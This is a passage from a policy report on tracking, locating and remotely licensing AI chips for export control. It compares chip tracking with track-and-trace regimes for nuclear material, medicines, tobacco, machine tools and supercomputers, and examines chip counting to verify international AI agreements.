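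In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported this as a claim that the H20 had these technologies built in. But Nvidia could have mature technologies without building them into the H20, and the statement described no test of the chip.

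Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. But in September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. The Chinese government also wants companies to buy domestic chips, so it is hard to say how much of this pressure came from a fear of back doors.

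Sponsors had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months before the summons, and in Transformer's view the bill had added to China's suspicions. If so, merely proposing to track chips caused trouble for their maker.

### Reporting to a foreign government

Friendly governments also have reason to be wary. If every data center in Malaysia reported to Nvidia, an American company would hold a detailed record of the country's AI computing capacity. The June amendment would let Commerce obtain that record, and US officials might then use it in trade talks unrelated to smuggling.

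The obligations would also be unequal, since an operator in Johor would have to report and a competitor in Texas would not. The amendment exempts chips in the United States, and EconoTimes reported that the software requirement Nvidia announced in November 2026 applies only to neoclouds outside the country.

Location checks can also serve a country's own interests. Semiconductor Engineering reports that companies already use signal timing to check that data is stored where it should be. An expired IETF draft specification, *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, describes a method meant to prove where these workloads run without the privacy drawbacks of older methods.

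A host government could therefore run the landmarks itself and send BIS only a pass or a fail for each chip. BIS would have to trust that government, but it could compare some results with those from a landmark in a neighboring country.

### From locating a chip to disabling it

Nobody can reliably stop a distant chip by sending it an order, because its owner can block the message. Designers therefore reverse the procedure, so that the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out a simple firmware design for this, known as offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues describe licenses that allow a fixed amount of computation. Combined with a location check, the system could work as follows:

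1. The chip's firmware counts the work done under the current license.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the server requests a new license, and a landmark times the chip's signed reply to a challenge.
3. If the reply is fast enough for the approved region, the licensing authority signs a new license for that chip.
4. The chip checks the signature and resets its counter.
5. If no valid license arrives, the chip stops or slows down when it has used up its allowance.

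If a license limits the amount of work a chip can do instead of the time it can run, the chip does not need a trustworthy clock. An H200 running at full speed performs about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> multiply-accumulate operations on 16-bit numbers in a week, so a license for that number would last two weeks at half speed.

A lock would make a smuggled chip nearly worthless, while tracking would only show that it was missing. *Superintelligence Strategy* supports both location limits and periodic authorization. IAPS expected that regulators might eventually lock chips remotely if they were in restricted places.

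Errors would be much more serious with an automatic lock than with a check that only raises an alarm. If 1 percent of lawful chips failed a weekly check and were locked, a training job on 1,000 GPUs would lose about ten, and losing even one can interrupt the whole job. Longer licenses would help. If chips renewed a seven-day license every day, the licensing service could be down for six days before any of them stopped. But a smuggler could use a stolen chip for up to a week.

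The licensing authority would also gain a powerful means of coercion. During a trade dispute, it could refuse to renew licenses for a whole country. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that whoever controls the landmarks could shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages. Anonymous messages would make it harder to single out a chip, but the controller could set the landmarks to ignore any chip that did not identify itself.

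If several governments shared control of the chips, accepting a license from any one of them would let a single government keep smuggled chips running, while requiring all of them to sign would let any one shut the chips down. Requiring a majority would avoid both extremes, but a bloc of governments could still act together against a rival.

A guaranteed minimum, such as a rule that chips in small clusters can always run, could limit the damage. But the makers could not reliably fix a loophole in this guarantee later, because owners could refuse the update.

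NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls kill switches a "single point of failure" and "a gift to hackers," and lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use NVIDIA's GPUs. The Chip Security Act would exclude most such equipment because it covers only data-center chips, but hospitals and governments also depend on data centers. An attacker could unlock smuggled chips by stealing the authority's signing key, or eventually stop lawful chips by disabling its servers.

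Nvidia's argument is strong against locks but weak against delay checks, which cannot stop a chip. Nvidia accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user." Its later requirement for neoclouds is less clearly optional, since a company that refuses the software may not get more chips. Faisal also reports that Nvidia can take chips back if a customer's data center falls behind schedule, so a supplier can have considerable power over its customers without a kill switch.

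*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. That standard seems sensible. Ordinary smuggling does not clearly meet it as long as BIS has not tried cheaper checks on a large scale.

### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

The Center argues that tracking would make American chips less attractive and lead other countries to buy from China. Nobody has measured how many buyers would switch, but supply figures suggest that few could have done so quickly. The CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with Chinese demand for about 1.8 million H20s. Transformer mentioned reports in 2025 that China hoped to triple its production the next year. If Huawei had tripled its output, its 600,000 chips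 would have equaled a third of that demand, leaving few for export. These figures come partly from an advocate, and Chinese output could grow a lot in the next few years.

Nvidia's behavior also counts against the claim. Faisal reports that demand for its GPUs still exceeds supply. The company has just made its terms stricter for many foreign customers, so it presumably does not expect most of them to leave. But customers may trust Nvidia more than they trust the US government, so they might accept the company's software and still object to a federal mandate.

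The Chip Security Act could eventually produce better evidence. FDD Action (2026) notes that the March version would make Commerce compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year, and the June amendment keeps this duty. To be useful here, the comparison would need to include sales that American companies lost and the reasons buyers gave.

### Safeguards

No single safeguard deals with all of these risks:

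| Safeguard | What it could prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data | Use of location records to study customers | Later demands for more data |
| Independent operators | One company or government controlling every result | Collusion, or pressure on the operators |
| Published code | Hidden functions in the owner's software | Misuse of the data after it arrives |
| Audits | Secret copying or sharing of records | Careless auditors, and abuse between audits |
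| Legal limits on use | Use of the data for unrelated purposes | Changes in the law, and weak remedies for foreigners |

Limits on data make enforcement harder. A long record of a chip's response times can show that the chip has moved, but it can also reveal when a company rearranged its servers. One compromise would be to delete the exact times after a few months and keep only the results.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers run the landmarks and that exporters or end users start each check when BIS asks. This gives owners some control, but the chipmaker still holds the measurements. An independent operator could hold them instead and tell BIS only about chips that failed a check. Auditors could then check whether the operator had kept or shared anything else.

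Published code is useful only if owners can confirm that they are running it. They could build the program from the published code and compare the result with what the maker supplied. For firmware, they could compare the digest of their build with the digest that the chip reports during attestation.

The June amendment would apply the existing confidentiality rules for export records to the new data. Those rules restrict publication but allow enforcement agencies to share information. A stricter law could limit use of the data to export enforcement, set a date for deleting it and punish misuse. Congress could also ban locks. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but chips already abroad would have no lock unless their owners installed firmware that contained one.

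## Track-and-trace systems for other controlled goods

Governments already make companies account for several other kinds of goods after they leave the factory. Over the years, these tracking systems have run into problems that chip tracking would also face, such as late reports, dishonest owners and too few inspectors. Some Japanese machine tools also have a lock that disables them if somebody moves them, which is the sort of lock that critics fear in AI chips.

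| Goods | What has an identity | Who reports | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Batches and containers, with their weight and composition | The plant's operator, through its government | International inspectors |
| Medicines | Each package | Makers, wholesalers and pharmacies | The companies that buy and dispense it |
| Cigarettes | Each pack | Makers and distributors | National authorities |
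| Machine tools | Each machine | The exporter | The maker's staff |
| Supercomputers | Each machine | The exporter | US officials |

### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Each operator keeps accounts of the nuclear material at its plant. The government sends the agency reports based on these accounts, including the initial report listed in the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they count and measure, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits.

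The main test is the same material balance as in a stocktake of chips. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the formula, which in plain words is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 200 sealed nuclear fuel assemblies, receives 60 and ships 50. It should have 210 at the end, but inspectors count 209. For countable items like these, the US Department of Energy says any difference between the two numbers indicates a problem, though it may only be an accounting mistake.

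A plant that processes plutonium as a powder or liquid has to measure it instead. Suppose it starts with 400 kilograms, receives 1,000, ships 980 and finishes with 417:

400 + 1,000 − 980 − 417 = 3 kilograms

The missing 3 kilograms may be stuck in the pipes, or may not be missing at all, because every measurement has an error. If the standard error is 1 kilogram for each stock and 2 kilograms each for receipts and shipments, the standard error of the balance is

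√(1² + 1² + 2² + 2²) = 3.2 kilograms

A difference of 3 kilograms is therefore unremarkable. But the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough for a nuclear explosive, is only 8 kilograms for plutonium. If inspectors accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they will investigate any difference above about 5.2 kilograms and detect the loss of 8 kilograms about 81 percent of the time. At a plant where all the errors were ten times larger, they would detect it only 8 percent of the time. Large plants therefore need other safeguards as well as good accounts.

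Accounts can also balance while a country builds weapons with material it never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had a large secret weapons program, some of it near sites the IAEA was inspecting. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) adds that a year later the IAEA found North Korea was hiding information about how much nuclear material it had produced. The IAEA has since worked much harder to find undeclared material.

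AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because inspectors can count them exactly, but unrecorded chips are harder to find because a chip in a box emits no radiation. Iraq's nuclear program is the more important precedent for a chip registry, because a registry could be accurate about every chip it lists and still omit a secret stock.

### Medicines

The US Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013 to keep counterfeit and stolen medicines away from patients. Each package has a square barcode containing a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date, according to Freyr Solutions' *DSCSA final compliance deadline for small dispensers*. Makers, wholesalers and pharmacies must pass electronic records of each package along the supply chain.

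This requirement was originally due to start in November 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first gave everyone another year. It then set staggered deadlines of May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers and November 2025 for larger pharmacies, according to its *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond the Stabilization Period*. The FDA wanted to give companies time to fix problems with their electronic data without interrupting the supply of medicines.

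Small pharmacies had until November 2026 to meet the electronic tracing requirements of the Drug Supply Chain Security Act. In August 2026 the FDA moved their deadline to November 27, 2027, 14 years after the law passed. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) explains that small pharmacies have fewer resources to build or buy the necessary systems. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines a small pharmacy as one whose owner has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians. These pharmacies do not have to tell the FDA that they are using the exemption, so the agency may not know where electronic tracing stops.

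The European Union chose a simpler design, which took effect in February 2019. The maker uploads each package's number to a shared database, and the pharmacy scans the package when it dispenses the medicine. The database then marks the number as used, so a second package with the same number sets off an alert. Nobody has to report every change of owner in between. Italy and Greece, which already had national systems, could wait until February 2025.

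Cost should be less of an obstacle for chips than for medicines. A few cents per scan matters for a cheap medicine, but even a $10 report would be only 0.03 percent of the price of a $30,000 chip. Delays like those with medicines are a more likely problem, because the chip trade also relies on many small resellers with little money for new software. The biggest difference is that a pharmacist doesn't want to dispense a fake and has a license to lose, whereas a company buying smuggled chips wants them and has a strong reason not to scan them.

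### Tobacco

Cigarette smuggling deprives governments of tax revenue. The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, a treaty under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, requires a secure, unique code on every pack. Police who find smuggled packs should be able to use the codes to learn where the packs were made and where they left the legal trade. *Protecting Your Country's Tobacco Track and Trace System From the Tobacco Industry* (2019), a policy brief from the campaign group Expose Tobacco, says the treaty's tracing system was a response to "overwhelming evidence" that tobacco companies had helped to smuggle their own cigarettes.

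The tobacco protocol bars governments from delegating their tracing duties to the tobacco industry, though they can still make the industry pay for the system. Officials who run a tracing system may deal with tobacco companies only as far as strictly necessary, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*.

The tobacco companies had their own system, Codentify. Philip Morris International patented this method of marking packs in the mid-2000s and licensed it to its main rivals for free in 2010. In 2016 Codentify passed to another company, Inexto, which kept links to Philip Morris. Public health researchers argue that Codentify does not meet the protocol's requirement that governments control the tracing system. They also accuse the tobacco companies of using third parties to gain influence over such systems.

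Countries build their own systems for tracking tobacco and are supposed to connect them through a global information-sharing point. Tobacco Tactics' *Track and Trace* gives September 2023 as the target date for cigarettes. In February 2024, governments meeting in Panama were still considering an interim platform for exchanging information, according to a briefing by the tobacco-control alliance GATC, *Tracking and Tracing Systems, including the global information-sharing focal point (Article 8)* (2024). An international chip registry would probably face similar delays if each country built its own database first.

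Nvidia's position only partly resembles that of the tobacco companies. It profits from sales to customers who may divert its chips, but nobody has shown that it organizes smuggling. It would also be hard to exclude from the tracking system, because only the maker can put a secret key in a chip. Governments could still apply the tobacco rule to the rest of the system by having an independent operator run the landmark servers and the registry. They may have less reason to do so than with tobacco, because a country that stops cigarette smuggling collects more tax, while Malaysia gains little revenue by stopping chips from going to China.

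### Machine tools

Computer-controlled machine tools can cut metal precisely enough to make missile parts. Foreign buyers of export-controlled Japanese models sign a pledge not to resell or re-export them without permission. Many of the machines also have a relocation detector that disables them after a move or a strong vibration, according to the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024).

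In November 2009, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) offered simpler paperwork for machines with detectors. METI's notice (2009) set these conditions:

- The maker guarantees that the machine will stop working if somebody moves it to another factory, building or even floor.
- The maker keeps the password that unlocks the machine, and needs the exporter's consent before giving it to anyone.
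- When a user asks to unlock a machine, the exporter checks whether the user has broken its pledge.

In return, the user could move the machine within the same country without asking the exporter first, as long as its ownership and the right to use it did not change. The user still had to ask for the machine to be unlocked.

American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that Mazak put detectors in all its new machines. DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes a GPS-based version. Staff register the machine's planned location and the name of the employee who will visit. That employee takes a GPS reading at the site, and the machine starts only if the reading matches the planned location.

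These visits account for much of the cost. Distributors kept breaking their pledges, so in 2014 METI made detectors compulsory for controlled machines that exporters sent to distributors' stocks in certain countries before finding a final buyer. The rule made such sales possible in China and India, but it also covered countries where exporters could previously sell without detectors. CISTEC (2015), a Japanese export-control center whose machine-tool group represents makers, asked METI to exempt seven Asian markets. Companies had told CISTEC that a detector made a small lathe too expensive to compete, and that firms without a local service network had to send someone from Japan to type in the password.

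Six years later, machine tools still accounted for almost all broken pledges. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC (2021) asked METI not to count an unauthorized move as a violation if the detector had locked the machine. Under their proposal, exporters would send photographs of the machine, its serial number and the locked screen. They argued that a locked machine can't make weapons, which is true as long as nobody removes the lock. But the number of violations shows that detectors do not stop people from moving machines.

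Some machine tools have reached forbidden users. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, August 2025) reported that more than 300 machines made by Japan's Tsugami went missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies. Investigators had traced about 30 to Russia. Japan told Tsugami to stop supporting the machines there because they could not be disabled remotely. It is unclear whether they had relocation detectors.

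The missing machines may be only a small part of the trade. According to StateWatch's *"Lost" Machines* (2025), Russian imports of Tsugami machines and parts rose from $2–3 million a year in 2020–2021 to more than $60 million in 2024. A Chinese dealer told StateWatch's undercover researchers that it could not supply Japanese-made machines but offered models from Tsugami's Chinese factory.

Customs data on this trade are unreliable. IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024) found that imports of all brands totaled at least 6.4 billion rubles (about $75 million) in 2023, and that Tsugami was not among the top ten. StateWatch puts Tsugami imports alone at more than $50 million that year.

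DMG MORI's machines have also reached Russia, although the company says it fits its relocation device to all of them. Morozova, Możański and Popovych (2026), in *Arming the Enemy*, found at least 48 shipments from Türkiye of machines made at the company's Polish factory. DMG MORI denied any part in illegal exports but said it could not rule out that others had bought its machines and exported them. The customs records show that the machines arrived, but not whether anyone could start them. Location tracking seems to deter some smugglers. One Russian dealer told IStories that it turned down machines with trackers, though other companies offered to disable the trackers.

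Ukrainian military intelligence wants makers of machine tools to track their machines continuously. It also says that Russian arms companies lease foreign machines partly to hide who is using them, according to ArmyInform's *DIU releases data on fifty foreign machine tools* (2026). As with rented chips, a machine's location alone would not reveal its user.

Checking a chip over the network is much cheaper than sending an employee to inspect a machine tool. But a machine tool weighs several tons and often needs specialists to install and repair it, which gives the maker other chances to notice that it has moved. A chip module offers fewer of these chances because it weighs a few kilograms and any competent technician can install it.

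### Supercomputers

In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of powerful computers much as it now controls AI chips. For some licenses, the exporter had to submit a Security Safeguard Plan, a list of precautions that the foreign user signed and agreed to follow. Sometimes the user's government also had to certify the plan.

The government relaxed these controls in the middle of the decade. This reduced the number of individual export licenses by almost 90 percent, according to the chairman of the Senate Subcommittee on International Security, Proliferation, and Federal Services. For many sales, exporters decided for themselves whether the buyer was a civilian. In 1997 it emerged that several computers had been shipped without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user.

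Congress responded by requiring the Commerce Department to check every computer above a certain speed that US companies exported to any of 50 countries of concern. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that teams of two agents usually traveled for two or three weeks at a time to make these visits, and that embassy staff did some of the checks. Inspectors recorded the serial number, looked for upgrades, asked who had remote access and why, and considered whether security at the site was suspiciously strict for a business.

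The law set no deadline for the visits. Commerce had completed only about a quarter of them when it reported on the first year's exports:

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5 percent |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51 percent |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64 percent |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69 percent |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 | 36 percent |
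| Total | 390 | 104 | 27 percent |

China refused visits to 105 of the computers because they had arrived before it agreed to inspections in June 1998. Another 82 lacked the Chinese certificate that the agreement required. All 104 completed checks were favorable, but they revealed almost nothing about China, which had received nearly half the computers. One unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

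Commerce complained that the visits took staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department had no analysis showing when that would happen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's website has a statement from the time predicting that single chips would exceed the original limit of 2,000 million operations a second by late 1999 or early 2000. The government raised its licensing thresholds in July 1999, but the law still required visits to every computer above the old limit.

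Buyers could also combine small computers into a large one, and the Bush administration later cited this as a reason for raising the thresholds again. IT World Canada reports that GAO considered the increases inadequately justified. GAO had earlier recommended studying whether manufacturers should modify exported computers to prevent upgrades, but according to GAO's records, the agencies never did so.

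AI chips could outgrow their controls in the same way if the thresholds stay fixed while ordinary computers improve. For now they are specialized, expensive and made in a few factories, so the argument that they are too common to control is much weaker than it was for the processors of 1999. The inspection record applies more directly to AI chips. Commerce could not visit 390 large computers in a year, even though each was at a single known address, so it could not visit every one of several million chips.

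## Counting chips for international AI agreements

Export controls apply to only some of the world's AI chips. An international agreement to limit or monitor AI development would have to cover nearly all of them, including those in American data centers and those China makes for itself. No such agreement exists, but researchers have worked out in some detail how governments could verify compliance with one.

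Suppose two governments agree not to train any AI model with more than a certain amount of computing. Each could let inspectors monitor the chips in its known data centers, but the inspectors would miss any data center they didn't know about. A government with 100,000 secret chips could train a prohibited model on them while obeying the rules everywhere else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, therefore divides verification into confirming that declared uses of chips follow the rules and confirming that there are no large undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, inspectors need to know how many chips each party has and where they are.

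Chips are easier to count than the other things AI development needs, because data and algorithms are easy to copy and electricity has many other uses. The count could also exclude most electronics. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023.

### From declaration to destruction

The proposals differ in detail, but a full procedure would look roughly like this:

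1. The parties decide which chips count and choose a baseline date.
2. Each party declares every such chip it holds on that date, with its model, identity and site. The list includes spare, broken and military chips.
3. Inspectors visit the declared sites, check a random sample against the list and install cameras to detect later removals.
4. Other inspectors count new chips at the factories.
5. The sender and receiver both report every transfer.
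6. Each party searches for undeclared sites and can demand to inspect a suspicious building.
7. Witnesses confirm the destruction of scrapped chips before anyone removes them from the count.
8. Inspectors regularly recalculate how many chips each party should have.

How intrusive the system is depends on which chips it counts. One of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which would cover many universities and small companies. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, and suggest that a limit in the hundreds of thousands might be more practical.

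The first declaration would be awkward for both sides. China would have to list smuggled chips, and would have reason to leave them out unless the United States promised not to use the list against the buyers and sellers. The United States would have to disclose where its largest clusters are, and an enemy could use that information to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were despite this risk.

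### Counting new and old production

New chips are easier to count than existing ones because so few factories can make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggests also tracking the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which could prevent secret production for years.

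Inspectors could check a factory's figures against those of its suppliers. Suppose a packaging plant reports 1,000,000 finished chips and 30,000 rejects, each with eight stacks of memory. It should have used 8.24 million stacks. If the memory makers delivered 8.4 million and the plant has none in storage, 160,000 stacks are unaccounted for, enough for 20,000 more chips.

This comparison would be unreliable if one government controlled both the packaging plant and the memory maker, because it could alter both sets of figures. Inspectors would then have to count chips on the production line. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor, and they think building a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now. Inspecting TSMC would also be diplomatically delicate, since its main factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its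 territory.

Past production is much harder to establish. Suppose foreign analysts know that a country's factory has processed 25,000 silicon wafers, each with room for 60 AI chips. If 60 percent of the chips worked, the factory produced 900,000 usable chips, but the total could be as low as 780,000 if the true share was 52 percent, or as high as 1,020,000 if it was 68 percent. The factory's own test records would show the true share, but a government planning to hide chips could alter them before inspectors arrived.

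### A balance for one country

The material balance that nuclear inspectors use can show how much these uncertainties matter. For chips, it is:

unexplained chips = made at home + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − scrapped − declared

The table applies it to a hypothetical country. For simplicity, every chip is as powerful as an H100. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in each figure.

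| Item | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Made at home | 900,000 | 120,000 |
| Legal imports | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Exports | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Scrapped | 150,000 | 30,000 |
| Declared and confirmed by inspectors | 2,250,000 | 10,000 |
| Unexplained | 50,000 | 236,000 |

If the errors are independent, they combine to about 236,000, by the same calculation as in the plutonium example. The 50,000 unexplained chips are therefore no evidence of cheating. But they don't show that the country is honest either. The highest hidden stock consistent with these figures, at 95 percent confidence, is

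50,000 + 1.645 × 236,000 = about 440,000 chips

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from smuggling and past production. If inspectors knew exactly how many chips smugglers had brought in, the limit would fall to about 260,000. If they also knew exactly how many the factory had made, it would fall to about 110,000.

A real balance for China could be even less certain. The assumed error for smuggling implies a 90 percent range of about 270,000 to 930,000 chips, but Epoch AI's range for China through 2025 is wider, at 290,000 to 1.6 million. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smuggling complicates future agreements because governments cannot easily trace or recover the chips. Better export enforcement now would therefore make a later treaty easier to verify, even if it recovered no chips.

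Once monitoring begins, the uncertainty grows slowly. If the country adds a million chips a year and inspectors lose track of 0.1 percent of them, the possible hidden stock grows by only 1,000 a year. The original 440,000 would remain the main problem until inspectors found better records or the chips wore out.

### How many chips a prohibited training run needs

O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier developers typically used more than 100,000 H100s to train a model. A hidden stock of 440,000 H100s could supply four such clusters. If inspectors accepted a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they would detect a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips from the balance only about 11 percent of the time.

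The largest data centers have since grown. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2 has the computing power of more than a million H100s, so the hidden chips would have less than half the power of the largest site. They might not be enough to overtake the leading developers, but they could still exceed a fixed limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a certain number of operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Assuming it achieves 40 percent of that during training, a 100-day run would need the following:

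| Proposed limit | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 290 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 2,900 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations (two proposals) | 290,000 |

The 440,000 hidden chips could reach even the highest limit in about 66 days. To rule out a secret run of that size lasting 100 days, inspectors would have to reduce their upper estimate of hidden chips to below 290,000. Better information about smuggling could achieve this in this example. No national count could rule out 290 hidden chips, which are about 0.01 percent of the country's total supply. An agreement with such a low limit would have to depend on informers and intelligence agencies to find secret sites.

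### Efficiency gains and dispersed training

Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability, by a factor of about three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, a model that takes 290,000 H100s today would take about 11,000 in three years and 1,200 in five. Even undisguised sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents are hard to detect, so the search for secret sites could become ineffective within about three years, and sooner if AI systems speed up research on algorithms.

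A government could also spread one training run over 20 clusters, each with 5,000 H100s and drawing about 6 MW, instead of building a single cluster of 100,000. Scher and Thiergart argue that even if this added 30 percent to the cost, a government determined to cheat could afford it. By the time they wrote, Google had already trained a Gemini model across several data centers.

Spreading training across many smaller clusters does not change the number of chips unaccounted for, however. Twenty missing clusters of 5,000 chips leave the same gap as one of 100,000. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for data centers.

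Efficiency gains are a stronger objection because they make the same gap more dangerous every year. Chip counting therefore cannot permanently prevent a government from reaching a fixed level of AI capability. It is better suited to an agreement about the most advanced models at any given time, because whoever has the most chips also benefits from better algorithms and will usually stay ahead. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the newest capabilities before they spread, while governments prepare defenses. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production or large research experiments, but that would also hold back useful work.

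### How treaty checks differ from export enforcement

Export inspectors ask to see the chips on their list to catch smugglers who pretend to still have chips that are gone. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to look for chips that are not on the list, because a government violating the treaty would hide chips it still had. Random checks and delay-based location checks would not find those chips, because they cover only registered ones.

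Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. The United States can rely on Nvidia's keys and certificates when it enforces its own export rules. But China has already accused Nvidia of possible back doors, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a certificate signed by Huawei. A chipmaker working with its government could even give two chips the same identity. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing chip designs, scanning finished chips to see whether they match, and taking a random sample apart. They have not shown that this would work for something as complex as an AI chip.

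A government that cheats would also have far more resources. Scher and Thiergart assume that it might spend billions of dollars on breaking an agreement and have unlimited physical access to its own chips. They doubt that the key in an H100 could withstand such an attacker. Simpler methods, such as seals, cameras and counts, may therefore be used first, and inspectors from both countries can understand them.

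An agreement between two countries might not be enough, because either could rent or hide chips in a third. Every country with many AI chips would have to join or accept inspections, including countries that had no part in negotiating the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and they treat this omission as a limitation of their study.

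### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, so that a failure in one would not defeat the others:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs records of the work it has done | Each side may distrust the other's chipmakers |
| Network taps | Jointly approved devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
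| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with the declared work and repeat parts of it | Measurements are imprecise, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
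| National intelligence | Each government uses its own spies and intercepts | Others cannot easily check the evidence |

Most of the technical methods show what known chips are doing and do not help find hidden ones. To exclude hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, or building chips and servers that block prohibited work. They treat satellite images and searches for secret sites only as supplements, because a determined government could evade them. Excellent monitoring of declared data centers would not make up for a poor chip count, because a violator would look for the weakest part of the system.

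The three methods that rely on people could begin soonest. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 95 percent. A government could lower that to about 22 percent by using only 50 people and choosing more loyal ones, each with a 0.5 percent chance of reporting. If AI systems did more of the engineering, the number of witnesses would fall further.

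Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but that cheaters could probably evade the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Replacing 4 million H100s because of security flaws would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

### MIRI's estimates of lead time

Scher and Thiergart compare two ways to locate chips. Inspectors could count them in person, or the chips could prove their own locations remotely. The survey rates all the methods below as highly feasible, assuming that governments strongly want an agreement:

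| Method | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips and checking identities on site | Under 1 year |
| Satellite search for data centers | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site | Under 2 years |
| Delay-based location checks | 2–4 years |
| Chips or packaging that show signs of tampering | 1–5 years |

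These estimates date from November 2024. Nvidia announced basic location software a year later, sooner than the table suggests, but the estimates were for a system that could resist a government. A separate secure processor, sealed in a box with the AI chip, would take an estimated one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and fit to existing chips, which inspectors would first have to find.

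Scher and Thiergart recommend starting to track existing chips before any treaty, and moving them into fewer, larger data centers so that there are fewer sites to inspect. Owners could still use their chips remotely. They also advise against putting AI clusters inside secret military sites, where governments would be least willing to admit foreign inspectors. Early tracking seems the most useful of these steps, because records made at the time of sale would reduce the two largest uncertainties in a later balance. A government could also begin tracking its own chips without a rival's consent.

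### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China discussed AI several times in 2026 but have announced no agreement on counting chips. Their talks in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November.

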